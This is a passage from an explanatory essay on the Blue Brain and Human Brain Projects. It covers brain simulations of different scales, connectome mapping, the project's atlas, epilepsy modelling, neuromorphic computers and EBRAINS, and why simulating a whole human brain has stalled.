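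It is not clear how much of the mouse neocortex the team had built by then. In 2020 Markram told Mackenzie that the predicted wiring "allows us now to build" a reconstruction of the whole neocortex, which suggests that the team had not yet finished one. Idan Segev, a neuroscientist at the Hebrew University who worked on the project, had said in a 2019 talk that the mouse cortex was complete but had become too heavy for the team's supercomputers, so on either account nobody had run the full model.

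The models the team did run were smaller. They included a circuit from the thalamus and a full-size model of CA1, a part of the rat hippocampus. The team also kept using the 2015 block. *In silico voltage-sensitive dye imaging reveals the emergent dynamics of cortical populations*, from 2021, described a model that joined seven copies of it, with about 219,000 neurons in total. Lab researchers can stain the cortex with a dye that lights up as the voltage changes. The team calculated what such a dye would show in the model, which makes it easier to compare a simulation with an experiment.

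Blue Brain's largest detailed simulation appeared in January 2026, more than a year after the project closed. Isbister and colleagues modelled eight areas of rat cortex that handle touch and other body sensations, using 4.2 million detailed neurons, about 135 times as many as in 2015. Many of the findings, however, came from a much smaller part of the model. Assessing *Modeling and simulation of neocortical micro- and mesocircuitry*, the editors of *eLife* called the results solid but thought the team could probably have obtained them from that part alone. Koch and Buice had similarly questioned whether detail within the cell was needed. The editors considered the release of the modelling platform a significant contribution, since other laboratories can now use it.

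When Blue Brain closed in December 2024, it had not published a simulation of a whole mouse brain made of detailed neurons. In 2020, Markram had expected a first draft of one between 2024 and 2028. The project's successor, the Open Brain Institute, is a non-profit foundation that lets researchers build and run simulations online with Blue Brain's models and software. It could still produce a draft by 2028.

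### Why neuron counts mislead

In 2005, before Markram made his promise, Eugene Izhikevich, a mathematician then working in San Diego, simulated a network with about as many neurons as a human brain. He ran 100 billion simple neurons on a cluster of 27 processors, and one second of activity took 50 days to simulate. He couldn't store the network's nearly 10^15 synapses, so the program generated them again at every step, which left the network with no lasting connections that could learn. The run showed little more than that a computer could complete the arithmetic.

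For his next large model, in 2008, Izhikevich worked with Gerald Edelman to simulate about a million neurons spread over the whole cortex. The model had a hundred-thousandth as many neurons as the 2005 run but was much more informative about brains. *Generative Models of Brain Dynamics* describes it as the first attempt to reconstruct the whole cortex. It had 22 basic types of neuron with simplified dendrites, long-range connections taken from scans of a human brain, local circuits based on the visual cortex of cats, and synapses that changed with activity. It produced rhythms like those of a human brain, though the results were extremely sensitive to the starting conditions.

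An IBM team led by Dharmendra Modha aimed for size, and in 2012 it simulated 530 billion neurons, six times as many as a human has. The simulation ran 1,542 times slower than real time, so one second of activity took about 26 minutes. It used the neurons of a computer chip that IBM was designing, each with about 260 synapses, compared with thousands for a human neuron. The team stated that it had not built a realistic simulation of a human brain.

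Markram had already attacked an earlier simulation by Modha's team in an angry letter in 2009. In Scientific American's *Another Perspective on Massive Brain Simulations*, the neuroscientist Sebastian Seung agreed that Blue Brain's neurons were more faithful to real ones than Modha's. But he added that an even simpler model, in which a neuron just adds up its weighted inputs, approximates many real neurons well and fails badly for some others. So Markram was right that the two teams were counting different things, but this alone doesn't show that a simulation's size should be measured in neurons like his.

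A rough calculation shows how much more computation detailed neuron models need than simple ones. Blue Brain's 2015 model needed about 1.3 billion calculations a second for each neuron. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that a mouse neuron modelled with one to five compartments needs between 0.3 and 4 million. One Blue Brain neuron therefore takes as much computation as several hundred to several thousand simple ones. Simulating Blue Brain's small piece of rat cortex took roughly as much computation as simulating 10 to 130 million simple neurons, a range that includes the number of neurons in a whole mouse brain.

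The closest anyone has come to simulating a human brain neuron by neuron is a 2024 run at Fudan University in Shanghai. According to Schons's *Building Brains on a Computer*, the researchers simulated 86 billion simple neurons on 14,000 GPUs, chips that do many calculations at once. The simulation ran at a 120th of real speed, so about five minutes of activity took some ten hours to compute. The researchers guessed the wiring from an MRI scan of one researcher's brain, and such a scan can't show individual cells, let alone synapses. Each neuron averaged about 600 synapses, a fifth to a tenth of the real number.

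Markram's last public deadline for simulating a human brain was 2023. The Fudan team matched the brain's neuron count a year later, but with the kind of model neuron that Markram had argued against throughout his career.

### Real wiring

The most convincing recent simulations are of much smaller brains. In 2024, after five years of work, researchers completed the connectome of an adult female fruit fly's brain, which has about 140,000 neurons. A map of a male fly's brain and nerve cord, with about 166,000 neurons, followed in 2025.

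That wiring allowed a group at the University of California, Berkeley, to run a new kind of test. The group simulated the female fly brain using the connections from the map, gave every neuron the same simple rule for adding up its inputs, and switched on the neurons that detect sugar. According to Schons, the resulting activity matched recordings from real flies reasonably well, and the model reproduced the circuits for feeding and grooming.

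Blue Brain had used the opposite combination, with elaborate neurons and predicted wiring. The fly model suggests that for some questions, exact wiring matters more than detail within each neuron. However, feeding and grooming are fairly direct responses to a stimulus. The researchers kept most of the simulated brain silent so that it wouldn't interfere, and the model can't fly, court or learn. Those abilities may need the detail that the model leaves out.

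Researchers have not mapped any mammal's whole brain, as they have the fly's. In 2025 they published a map of a cubic millimetre of mouse visual cortex, with roughly 120,000 neurons and 523 million synapses. Software found the synapses, and people have checked only a small fraction of the neurons by hand. Researchers had also recorded the activity of tens of thousands of these neurons while the mouse watched films, so they can compare wiring with activity in the same animal, which is very rare. The goal of the next projects is to map ten cubic millimetres. The largest human map covers a similar-sized fragment of temporal cortex to the 2025 mouse map, less than a millionth of the brain. Researchers have fully checked 104 of its roughly 16,000 neurons.

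Brain mapping has progressed quickly. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that the cost of reconstructing a neuron fell from $16,500 in the first worm connectome to about $100 in recent work on young zebrafish, mainly because software now does most of the tracing.

Simulations of mammalian brains still rely on estimates for most of their wiring. *Multi-scale spiking network model of human cerebral cortex* describes a 2024 model of one half of the human cortex. The model represents each area by a small patch with its full density of cells, for a total of 3.5 million point neurons and 43 billion synapses. The team filled gaps in the human data with patterns found in other species. The model's activity resembled some features of recordings from people at rest, but only after the team strengthened the connections between areas.

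In November 2025 researchers from the Allen Institute and the University of Electro-Communications in Tokyo reported a simulation of the whole mouse cortex on the Japanese supercomputer Fugaku. It had about 9 million neurons, each divided into compartments, and 26 billion synapses. One second of activity took about half a minute to compute. This is close to the mouse simulation Markram had wanted, though it leaves out the rest of the brain. The achievement was mainly in computing, and a model can run well even if its connections are wrong.

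Exascale computers have also arrived. Late in 2025, scientists at the Jülich Research Centre in Germany projected from smaller tests that their new machine, JUPITER, could hold 20 billion point neurons and 100 trillion synapses, about the size of the human cerebral cortex. In 2012 Markram had expected a machine of this class to hold a whole human brain made of far more complex cells.

*State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance*, a short summary of the report by Zanichelli and colleagues, suggests that emulations of animals with fewer than a million neurons could arrive within the decade, for a few hundred million dollars at most. Two of the report's authors have a stake in this work, since Philip Shiu led the fly model and Anton Arkhipov took part in the Fugaku simulation. Even so, the report gave no published simulation high scores on all ten of the aspects it rated, which included connectivity,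 learning and behaviour.

The table gives the largest simulation that a team has actually run at each level of detail.

| Level of detail | Simulation | Neurons | Source of the wiring | Main limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Populations of cells | Human Brain Project models | Whole human brain, but no individual cells | Brain scans | Cannot show what any one neuron does |
| Point neurons, artificial network | IBM, 2012 | 530 billion | Designed for a computer chip | 1,542 times slower than real time; not meant to be realistic |
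| Point neurons, network based on a human brain | Fudan University, 2024 | 86 billion | Estimated from an MRI scan | 120 times slower than real time; too few synapses |
| Point neurons, mapped connections | Berkeley fruit fly model, 2024 | About 140,000 | Connectome of one fly | Most of the brain silenced; no learning |
| Detailed neurons | Mouse cortex on Fugaku, 2025 | About 9 million | Mostly estimated | Cortex only; mainly a test of computing |
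| Detailed neurons, Blue Brain's largest | Isbister and colleagues, 2026 | 4.2 million | Predicted by rules | Many findings came from a much smaller part |

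## What did the Human Brain Project deliver instead?

By September 2023 the Human Brain Project had produced a detailed atlas of the human brain, models of individual patients' brains for epilepsy surgeons, and improved versions of two computers that imitate networks of neurons. It had also built EBRAINS, a platform that gives researchers access to these tools. In *Pioneering Digital Neuroscience*, a brochure from the project's last weeks, the project's leaders quoted a goal that the consortium had set in 2012, to "lay the technical foundations for a new model of ICT-based brain research", and declared that the project had delivered.

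The quotation is fair, but in the same year Markram forecast a human brain simulation by the end of the decade. The brochure's chapter on supercomputers also mentions "the original aim of large-scale, detailed brain simulations", which it describes as a task for future machines.

### How the goal changed

In 2016 the project opened its six computing platforms to outside researchers. Katrin Amunts, a neuroscientist at the Jülich Research Centre who became scientific director that year, later told Scientific American that the platforms were "rather independent" at first.

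After the mediation, the project brought back cognitive neuroscience and set up "co-design" projects, in which neuroscientists with a particular question worked with the engineers building the tools. This improved on the early research on cognition, which Pipa and colleagues found had produced "no major breakthroughs". They also couldn't tell whether other parts of the project had used the data from that research. The later work concentrated on fewer topics, and the project used it in its models and robots.

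The computing plan became more modest too. In 2010 the consortium wanted to design and build an exascale computer. After neuroscientists tried two pilot supercomputers in 2016, the project concluded that they mainly needed data storage and cloud services connected to existing machines. Six national computing centres supplied these through a shared service called Fenix. When the Human Brain Project began, only a handful of neuroscience projects had supercomputer time. By 2023 Fenix had given computing time to 185 projects, 101 of them in neuroscience.

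From 2018 the project merged the six platforms into EBRAINS, which it launched in 2019. In its final phase, from April 2020, it concentrated on three areas of research and built six "showcases" to show that its tools worked together. In one, a neural network learned to handle objects with a simulated robot hand. Another modelled how the loss of connections between the two halves of the brain might explain why thinking declines more in some people than in others as they age.

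None of the showcases simulated a whole human brain cell by cell. Pipa and colleagues noted that this would take more computing power than most researchers can get.

### The atlas

To make the human atlas, researchers cut the brains of deceased people into sections 20 micrometres thick, stained the cell bodies and scanned each section. They drew borders between areas where the size, density and layering of the cells changed, then combined the scans into a three-dimensional map.

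The borders between brain areas vary from person to person, so the atlas gives, for each point, the probability that it belongs to a particular area, based on several people's brains. It covers more than 200 areas, including six in the prefrontal cortex that nobody had described before. Researchers have linked these maps to data on gene activity, on the receptors that respond to chemical messengers, and on the main fibre tracts, mapped from scans of 78 healthy people.

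The atlas also includes BigBrain, a reconstruction of one person's brain at nearly single-cell resolution. Amunts and her colleagues published it in June 2013, a few months before the Human Brain Project started, so the atlas is not entirely the project's work.

Researchers studying depression used the atlas to compare brain scans of 73 people with the condition and 73 without. The frontal pole, at the front of the brain, looks like a single region on an ordinary scan, but its cells show that it consists of two areas. The researchers found that the area nearer the midline on the left side distinguished the two groups best. Without the atlas, they would have had to average the two areas together.

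The project also made atlases of the rat and macaque brains, and researchers have downloaded the rat atlas more than 30,000 times. A modeller can look up the position of an area or the path of a fibre tract in the project's atlases, but they don't show which neuron connects to which.

### Brain models for epilepsy surgery

About a third of people with epilepsy still have seizures despite taking medication. Surgeons can remove the tissue where the seizures start in some of them, but 40 to 50 per cent of those patients continue to have seizures, and that figure has barely improved in 50 years.

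Finding the right tissue is the hard part. In difficult cases, doctors put electrodes deep into the brain and wait for a seizure. According to *Multimodal neuroimaging fusion in presurgical evaluation of drug-resistant epilepsy*, a 2026 review, this is still the definitive test, but the electrodes record from only the small volume of tissue they reach. A seizure can also spread to several regions so quickly that its origin is unclear.

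Viktor Jirsa's group at Aix-Marseille University developed the Virtual Epileptic Patient to work out the origin from these incomplete recordings. Wang, Dollomaja and colleagues (2025), in *Virtual brain twins for stimulation in epilepsy*, describe the method:

1. One MRI scan gives the shape of the patient's brain. A second type of scan gives an estimate of how strongly its regions are connected.
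2. The modellers give every region the same equations, which can produce the start, spread and end of a seizure. One number for each region sets how easily it seizes.
3. The program calculates what the implanted electrodes would record during a simulated seizure.
4. It then searches for the numbers that make the simulated recordings resemble the real ones.

The last step uses Bayes' rule,

p(x | y) ∝ p(y | x) · p(x)

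where x is the set of numbers for all the regions and y is the recorded seizure. The first term on the right is how probable the recording would be if x were correct. The second is how plausible x was beforehand, and here the program treats every region as healthy until the recordings suggest otherwise. Many different sets of numbers can fit one recording, so the program gives a range for each region instead of a single value.

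In one 23-year-old woman, the model traced three seizures to the same region at the back of the left hemisphere. Surgeons removed much of that region, and she had almost no seizures afterwards.

This is very different from the simulation Markram had in mind. Even in the most detailed version, one set of equations represents about ten square millimetres of cortex, an area with hundreds of thousands of neurons. The modellers also choose the equations because they produce seizures, which is the reverse of Blue Brain's bottom-up method. Pipa and colleagues called personalised modelling an "unforeseen" result of the project and noted that models of this type can't yet represent cognition.

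### The EPINOV trial

Jirsa's group first tested the method on records from 53 past patients. Physics World's *virtual brain helps improve the outcome of epilepsy surgery* reported that, in patients who still had seizures after surgery, on average about 41 per cent of the regions the model identified as causing seizures counted as false positives. The share was smaller in patients whose surgery had worked. The researchers thought that many of these false positives were diseased tissue that the surgeons had left behind. That may be right, but surgery often fails because the case is difficult, and the model may also make more mistakes in difficult cases.

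A randomised trial called EPINOV, which began in June 2019, can settle this. *Improving EPilepsy Surgery Management and progNOsis Using Virtual Epileptic Patient Software (VEP)* (2018), trials.co's copy of the official registry entry, describes the design. The participants are 12 to 65 years old, have epilepsy that drugs don't control, and need implanted electrodes. The investigators randomly assign them to two groups, and only one group's doctors see the model's results when planning surgery. The main measure is how many patients have no seizures and no disabling side effects after 12 months. Doctors know which group each patient is in, which could influence their judgement of side effects.

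Scientific American reported in August 2023 that the trial had recruited 356 people in 11 French hospitals. The actual enrolment may have been lower, because 356 is also the target in the registry entry, and Pipa and colleagues still called it the expected number in 2024. They gave the number of hospitals as 13.

Even with all 356 patients, the trial can reliably detect only a large benefit. If about half of the patients normally become seizure-free, the groups are equal in size and everyone has surgery, the model would have to raise the success rate by about 15 percentage points for the trial to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the improvement. Some patients with implanted electrodes turn out to be unsuitable for surgery, so the benefit would have to be even larger.

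The trial's results are late. The Human Brain Project had expected the trial to end in 2025. At an EBRAINS public session on 9 December 2025, the researchers presented two individual cases but no comparison of the groups. In one case, modelling suggested that removing less tissue could have stopped the seizures, but nobody can check this now. According to EBRAINS's *EPINOV Clinical Trial*, the evaluation phase was due to finish by late 2026, with the analysis to follow. The team had not published the trial's main result by early December 2026.

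A good result would be a real achievement for the project, but it wouldn't put the software into hospitals straight away. VB-Tech, the company commercialising it, will need further clinical studies of its own version.

### SpiNNaker and BrainScaleS

Neuromorphic computers copy some features of the brain in their hardware. Large simulations on ordinary supercomputers use a lot of electricity and run too slowly to study learning or development, which take hours or days.

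The Human Brain Project supported two machines that take different approaches to this problem. SpiNNaker, from the University of Manchester, is digital. It consists of a very large number of simple processors of the type used in mobile phones, with connections designed to carry the short messages that represent spikes. It updates its neurons every millisecond and runs in real time, so it can control a robot.

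BrainScaleS, from Heidelberg University, is analogue. Its electronic circuits have voltages that change in a similar way to a neuron's, so it doesn't need to calculate them step by step. The circuits are small and run about 10,000 times faster than real neurons, so a day of activity takes about nine seconds. The second version can also model the branches of a neuron's dendrites.

Both machines existed before the Human Brain Project. The project paid for most of the software that let outsiders use them and supported the development of second-generation chips. SpiNNaker was the first machine to run a standard model of a small piece of cortex in real time. Teams using other hardware soon matched it, though with much newer technology. A Dresden company now sells systems based on SpiNNaker2, and BMW and the chipmaker Infineon have tried them in pilot projects.

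The project had intended the machines mainly for brain research. Its proposal didn't mention AI, which grew into a large industry during the same ten years, mostly on GPUs. By the end of the project, researchers were more interested in whether neuromorphic chips could reduce AI's energy use. A team in Graz, working with Intel, used the company's own neuromorphic chip to cut the energy needed for a task to as little as a sixteenth.

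### EBRAINS and its funding

EBRAINS brings these tools together with data from many laboratories. Its central part is the Knowledge Graph, a searchable catalogue. When a laboratory submits a dataset, curators describe it in a standard format and link it to software that can analyse it. Many datasets are also assigned a position in one of the brain atlases, so a researcher can choose an area, find recordings from it, and use them in a model that runs on one of the Fenix computers. Researchers can also combine the simulation programs, so that one simulates individual neurons in a small region while another simulates the rest of the brain in less detail.

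When the project ended, EBRAINS had 1,029 datasets, 250 models and about 160 tools. Some of the best-known tools, including the simulation programs NEURON and NEST, are older than the project.

Medical records can't be shared so freely, so the project built a system in which hospitals keep their own data, analyse it on site and send out only combined results. This protects patients' privacy and could help with rare diseases, since one hospital may see only a few cases. The system had a network of 60 European centres by 2023, but Pipa and colleagues found that its use "has remained limited".

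In March 2023 the Commission turned down an application for €38 million to keep EBRAINS running. It reopened the call in June, after negotiations with the project, and in January 2024 it launched EBRAINS 2.0, with €38 million to spend by the end of 2026, or about €13 million a year. In its last phase the Human Brain Project had received about €43 million a year from the EU, although much of that was for research.

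EBRAINS has been on the official roadmap of European research infrastructures since 2021. The listing did not prevent the refusal two years later, so it doesn't guarantee money after 2026. Eleven countries were setting up national branches of EBRAINS when the project ended. Pipa and colleagues expected it to look for paying users too, but warned that it needed to become easier to use, that its tools come with a confusing mix of software licences, and that it would need more public money to grow.

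### The Commission's assessment

The Commission published its ten-year assessment in 2024. The five experts who wrote it work in neuroscience, psychology and engineering, four at universities and one at a neurotechnology company in Barcelona. They concluded that the project had "a transformative impact" on several fields, and they counted more than 3,000 publications, 12 start-up companies and 92 patent applications. The project also exceeded nine of its 15 performance indicators.

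None of the five belonged to the project, but all had taken part in its regular reviews for the Commission. The only interviewees they named were three of the project's own scientists, including Amunts. Some passages, such as the one on the "rich toolbox" available through EBRAINS, are almost identical to text in the project's brochure.

The indicators measure activity, so a project could exceed all 15 without coming any closer to simulating a brain. Counting the institutions that use a shared platform makes sense if the goal is to build one, and the project did especially well on those counts. But the project chose the indicators itself, and at best it barely met six of them.

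Some of the counts are also less reliable than they look. The brochure lists 8,475 "returning users" of EBRAINS over a year. Pipa and colleagues warned that the user figures may include people who logged in only once, and they didn't know how many users came from outside the project. They thought even a lower number would be good for such a new platform. Twelve of the patent applications had succeeded, but the list includes an American patent on a test for consciousness whose number dates it to mid-2013, before the project began.

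The detailed chapters are more critical than the summary. The experts found the work on brain-inspired AI "quite fragmented", with few of its results available on EBRAINS, and they thought the robotics programme lacked an overall strategy. They also wrote that scientists still don't fully understand the human brain, just as they didn't in 2013.

### "Bits of the brain"

Several neuroscientists had already given harsher verdicts to Nature in August 2023, in the article that Scientific American reprinted. Frégnac, who was still a member of the project, called its results "fragmented and mosaic-like". Fred Wolf, a theorist in Göttingen who left the project after signing the open letter, said he would have expected a conceptual breakthrough in ten years but didn't see one. David Hansel, a Paris neuroscientist who was never a member, said that the project had no list of reasonable questions to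 answer, because its goal was basically "to understand the brain".

John Ngai, who directs the American BRAIN Initiative, defended the emphasis on collecting data. He said that big science "is not always about moonshots", especially when the steps towards a major goal are uncertain, and he considered EBRAINS a valuable tool. Ngai runs a programme that develops tools, so he has reason to favour this view. His argument is still a good defence of what the project did after 2015, but not of the original plan, which was a moonshot with very uncertain steps.

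Amunts agreed that the parts of the project had been too separate, and said people working on a project of this size have to learn as they go. When the assessment came out, she said in EBRAINS's *Independent expert report* that the project had aimed to change how neuroscience is done in the age of digital tools, and that it had succeeded.

The two sides disagree more about what the project should have produced than about what it did produce. It did reasonably well at providing research tools, and the atlas in particular will probably be useful for a long time. Wolf's standard is stricter, but fair for a project that promised a new understanding of the brain. Pipa and colleagues don't name a discovery that would meet it.

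It is harder to say whether the tools were worth €607 million. Pipa and colleagues argue that smaller projects could not have brought so many fields together. They may be right about that, but they did not compare the results with what the same money might have achieved through ordinary research grants, which is how the protesters had wanted to spend it.

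## Why did the route to a whole human brain stall?

People who followed the two projects have blamed missing data, slow computers, a poor understanding of how brains work, the lack of any way to make the model learn, and the turmoil and funding shortfall in the Human Brain Project. All of these problems were real, and cases where one was absent help show how much it mattered. If slow computers were the main obstacle, researchers should have succeeded long ago with animals that have very few neurons. If the turmoil was to blame, Blue Brain should have got much further, because it kept its founder and its goal.

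### Missing data

Markram's own explanation in 2020 was mostly about data. He told Mackenzie he had expected "massive amounts of experimental data" to become openly available, with neuroscientists putting their results in databases and international bodies agreeing on how to label them. He said the field had made a lot of progress but was still far from a global standard.

Nobody had made most of the measurements, so slow sharing can't be the whole problem. Laboratories had studied only a handful of the 3,025 possible kinds of connection in Blue Brain's block of rat cortex. The slow-sharing explanation is also awkward for Markram, because his method was supposed to cope with sparse data. In 2012 he wrote in Scientific American's *A Countdown to a Digital Simulation of Every Last Neuron* that the work could start before anyone had solved all the brain's mysteries, and that scientists would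 fill in the "holes" as they went. He told Mackenzie that most connections form where the branches of two neurons happen to meet, and his team's program predicted the wiring on that basis.

To check such predictions across a whole brain, researchers would need a connectome, and they don't have one for any mammal. *Scaling up connectomics*, a 2023 report from the British research charity Wellcome, examined what it would take to map a mouse brain. According to Schons's summary of the figures, 20 electron microscopes would have to run in parallel for about five years, at a cost of $200 million to $300 million. Software would trace the neurons through the images, but people would have to correct it where it broke one neuron into pieces or merged two into one. This proofreading would cost another $7 billion to $21 billion. Wellcome put the labour at about 100,000 person-years.

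Even that labour estimate may have been optimistic. It works out at about three hours for each of the mouse's 70 million neurons, but Schons reports that proofreading one mouse neuron can take 40 hours or more. He puts the current cost at about $1,000 per neuron, or $70 billion for the whole brain.

More recent estimates are far lower. Google released a tracing program called PATHFINDER in 2025 that, according to Schons, reduces human proofreading by a factor of about 80. Applied to Wellcome's range, that would bring the cost of proofreading down to between $90 million and $260 million. Two other techniques could help:

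- Expansion microscopy swells the tissue to as much as 20 times its normal size, so that researchers can trace neurons with light microscopes.
- Protein barcodes give each neuron its own combination of labels, which makes it easier to tell apart from its neighbours. E11 Bio (2024), the non-profit developing them, described human proofreading as the one major cost bottleneck.

Early in his essay, Schons says these advances offer a way to map a mouse brain in about five years for $100 million. Later he puts the cost of the first mouse connectome in the "low hundreds of millions". IFP, an American think tank, suggests the cost could soon be closer to $30 million.

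These are forecasts by people who want the work to go ahead, and nobody has yet mapped a whole mouse brain. The map of a cubic millimetre of mouse cortex published in 2025 took more than 150 scientists over seven years, according to NIH's *Scientists map unprecedented detail of connections and visual perception*. A whole mouse brain is about 500 times as big as that sample. A human brain is about 2,400 times as big as a mouse brain, according to *Comparative prospects of imaging methods for whole-brain mammalian connectomics* (2024). Schons estimates by simple extrapolation that the first human connectome would cost about $100 billion. The American programme that hopes to map the whole mouse brain plans to map the human brain only at a lower resolution, according to NIH BRAIN Initiative's *How a Cubic Millimeter of Brain Can Change Neuroscience*.

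So Markram was right that his team could not wait for a map. The Human Brain Project's planned €1 billion budget would not have covered proofreading a map of one mouse brain at 2023 prices. But without a map, nobody could check whether the predicted wiring of a whole brain was good enough.

A map would not supply all the missing numbers either. Electron microscope images show where synapses are but very little about the molecules in them, including the ion channels and receptors that determine how a neuron responds. Modellers need recordings from living brains to set the missing values. The largest recordings in mice sample about a million neurons about 20 times a second. Recording every neuron in a mouse brain 200 times a second, roughly the rate needed to follow individual spikes, would produce 700 times as much data. Zanichelli and colleagues expect recordings of whole mammalian brains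 to remain extremely difficult for the foreseeable future because of physical limits on the methods.

Ideally, the recordings and the map would come from the same animal. A group from Harvard, Google and the Janelia research centre has done this with a larval zebrafish. After hundreds of attempts, the researchers recorded 70,000 neurons while the fish performed tasks, then scanned its brain with an electron microscope. According to Schons, the work has cost more than $10 million since 2019, and the proofreading was unfinished when he wrote.

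### Computing power

In 2012 Markram said that simulating a human brain would take an exascale computer. Such computers arrived in the 2020s, but nobody has used one to simulate a human brain with detailed models of neurons. Computing power was therefore not the only obstacle, though it may still have been one.

Markram told Mackenzie in 2020 that simulating a human brain needed a computer 1,000 times as powerful as his team's, which he said was "of course not the biggest one existing". If Blue Brain's computer was in the petaflop range, he was asking for an exascale computer, about the same as in 2012. But judging by the 2015 model, an exascale computer would run a human brain about a hundred times slower than real time, even if everything else worked perfectly.

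Zanichelli and colleagues think the main hardware limits on simulating large brains are now memory and the speed at which processors can exchange data, not how fast they can calculate. When the Fudan University team simulated 86 billion simple neurons in 2024, the processors spent much of their time waiting for messages from one another. Schons estimates that simulating a human brain with even the simplest neurons would require about 20,000 modern GPUs and one to three petabytes of memory.

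Blue Brain was also short of computing power. By 2019, its model of the mouse cortex was too demanding for the project's own computers. A faster computer would have let the team run a mouse model, but not a human one, because the team had not started on the human brain. Markram said there was far less data for humans and that his team needed to practise on mice first.

Small brains are a clearer test of whether computing power is the main obstacle. According to Schons, a single chip from the 1980s could run about 2,000 simple neurons, more than six times as many as the roundworm *C. elegans* has. If computing power were the main obstacle, someone should have built a convincing digital worm decades ago.

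### The worm with a complete wiring diagram

Researchers published the wiring of the worm *C. elegans* in 1986, after about 15 years of work. They traced its 302 neurons largely by hand, with coloured pens on printed images, and found about 5,000 chemical synapses and 600 gap junctions, which are direct electrical links between cells. The map combined sections from several worms, but other teams have since mapped about ten individual worms.

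Forty years after the first map, no model reproduces everything the worm does. OpenWorm, a volunteer project that began in 2011, has a simulated worm that can crawl. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, its nervous system drives the body but gets no sensory information back, and the simulated worm can't yet follow a chemical trail or learn. BAAIWorm, a 2024 model, connects the nervous system, the body and the surroundings, and reproduces the worm's zigzag movement. Real worms also sleep, search for mates, and learn to associate smells with food.

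The wiring diagram leaves out a lot that affects the worm's behaviour:

- It doesn't show how each neuron responds to its inputs. Most worm neurons probably don't fire spikes at all but change their voltage gradually. Researchers have measured only a small number of the ion channels directly, so OpenWorm's modellers had to estimate many values from other species.
- It doesn't show signals that travel outside synapses. The worm has more than 300 neuropeptides, small molecules that can act on distant cells. In a 2023 experiment, researchers activated neurons with light and watched how others responded, covering 23,433 pairs. The signals often took different routes from those the wiring predicted, because of chemicals released outside the synapses.
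- It is a snapshot, so it doesn't show how connections change as the worm learns.

The worm is a hard test in some ways. Its body twists so much that its neurons are harder to record than those of some larger animals, and the best recordings capture only about half of them at once. The Berkeley fruit fly simulation suggests that insects may also be easier to model from wiring alone. The worm shows that a complete map is not always enough, but it doesn't show that maps are useless.

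Much of what the worm models lack is also data, such as synapse strengths and ion channel properties. But nobody knew beforehand which of these data were essential, and that is a problem of understanding. Someone planning a worm simulation in 1986 might reasonably have collected more wiring diagrams and ignored the neuropeptides. Planning a human brain simulation involves the same kind of guess, with 280 million times as many neurons.

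### Why a model can match the recordings and still be wrong

With much better recordings, modellers would adjust their neurons until the simulated activity matched the real activity, but very different settings can give the same match, a property biologists call degeneracy.

A simplified version of the neuron equation shows why. If a cell receives steady input, its voltage settles at

V = (g_L·E_L + g_E·E_E + g_I·E_I) / (g_L + g_E + g_I)

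Here g_L, g_E and g_I are the conductances of the leak, excitatory synapses and inhibitory synapses, and each E is the voltage towards which the corresponding current pulls the cell. The result is a weighted average, so a cell can reach the same voltage with a little excitation and almost no inhibition, or with a lot of both.

The table gives three made-up cells. Each has a leak of 10 nanosiemens (a unit of conductance), and the three currents pull the voltage towards −70, 0 and −80 millivolts respectively.

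| Excitation (nS) | Inhibition (nS) | Voltage | Voltage after adding 5 nS of excitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | −60 mV | −43 mV |
| 5 | 10 | −60 mV | −50 mV |
| 15 | 40 | −60 mV | −56 mV |

Someone who recorded only the starting voltage could not tell these cells apart. But when the same new input arrives, a cell that fires at −45 millivolts will fire in the first case and not in the other two. A model that matched the first recording could therefore be wrong about the cell's response.

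Eve Marder, who criticised the Human Brain Project's approach, has spent decades studying this problem in the small circuits that move the stomachs of crabs and lobsters. In 2004 she and two colleagues simulated about 20 million versions of a simplified three-cell circuit, each with a different combination of cell properties and synaptic strengths. About 450,000 produced a rhythm within the range seen in real animals, even though their settings varied widely. Her laboratory also found that the properties of the real cells differ several-fold from one animal to another.

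The same thing happens in the cortex. In his 2021 critique, Frégnac cited recordings from living animals in which different combinations of excitation and inhibition led to the same spikes. He added that a cell silenced by strong inhibition can look just like a cell at rest unless the researcher also measures the conductances.

This matters for the medical uses Markram had in mind. A drug changes particular channels or receptors, so a model with the wrong ones may predict the wrong effect even if it matches the healthy brain well. Zanichelli and colleagues conclude that passive recordings often can't determine a model's parameter values, and that researchers need to stimulate or silence particular neurons and see how the others respond. Blue Brain's calcium experiment came close to such a test, but it checked only one broad effect.

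Degeneracy helps simulation in one way, because if many settings work, modellers don't have to find the exact ones in a particular brain. But they do need to know what the circuit should do to tell which settings work. Marder's group could pick out the successful circuits because biologists know the rhythm that this circuit is supposed to produce. Nobody can say nearly as precisely what a block of rat cortex is supposed to do.

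Frégnac quotes Markram as saying that if a simulation fails, one could at least conclude that "all you put into the model was not enough". That's true, but with so many uncertain values, a failure does little to show what to add or correct.

### Realistic activity without behaviour

Frégnac's main objection was that Blue Brain had no link to behaviour. The team set up its model largely with data from brain slices kept at room temperature. The model received no sensory input that depended on its own actions and had no task to perform, so Frégnac thought it would be overwhelmingly difficult to check whether the simulation worked as a brain.

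Frégnac also warned against treating lifelike activity as proof. The Blue Brain team was encouraged when its model produced sparse firing and waves of activity that spread across the tissue, as in living brains. But much simpler large models produce similar patterns, so the patterns can't show that the detailed model is right. Frégnac contrasted this with the Moon landings, where everyone knew that success meant bringing the astronauts back safely. He could not find an equally objective measure for either brain project.

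A circuit can fire realistically without doing anything useful because its abilities depend on which particular synapses are strong, not only on how many are. For example, shuffling the connection strengths within each layer of an artificial neural network trained to recognise faces leaves their average and spread unchanged, but the network no longer recognises anyone. Similarly, Blue Brain's model had roughly the right number and mix of synapses, but their strengths did not encode anything a rat had learned.

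In 2015, critics told Scientific American that copying a computer's hardware atom by atom would reveal little about its software. That comparison is too pessimistic for an exact copy of a brain, because the brain's "software" is largely in its synapses and would be copied with them. But it is fair for Blue Brain, which was building an average brain rather than copying a particular one.

### How would it learn?

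To give a model useful synapses, modellers must either copy them from an adult brain or have the model learn. Copying requires a connectome and a reliable way to infer how a synapse behaves from how it looks. Zanichelli and colleagues describe the general problem of inferring function from structure as unsolved.

Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of artificial neural networks, thought the plan failed here. In July 2014, the week of the open letter, he told a Canadian newspaper that the project's leaders "have no clue how to get a large system like that to learn".

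Most artificial networks learn using backpropagation, an algorithm that calculates how much each connection contributed to an error so that training can adjust it. Neuroscientists know several rules by which a single synapse changes, including the timing rule that Markram helped to discover. But the basic timing rule depends only on when the two connected cells fire, not on whether the animal found food. The brain must have some way of strengthening the synapses that helped, perhaps using chemicals such as dopamine to signal a reward. Nobody knows how it does this across billions of neurons, and the 2015 model left out both learning and those chemicals.

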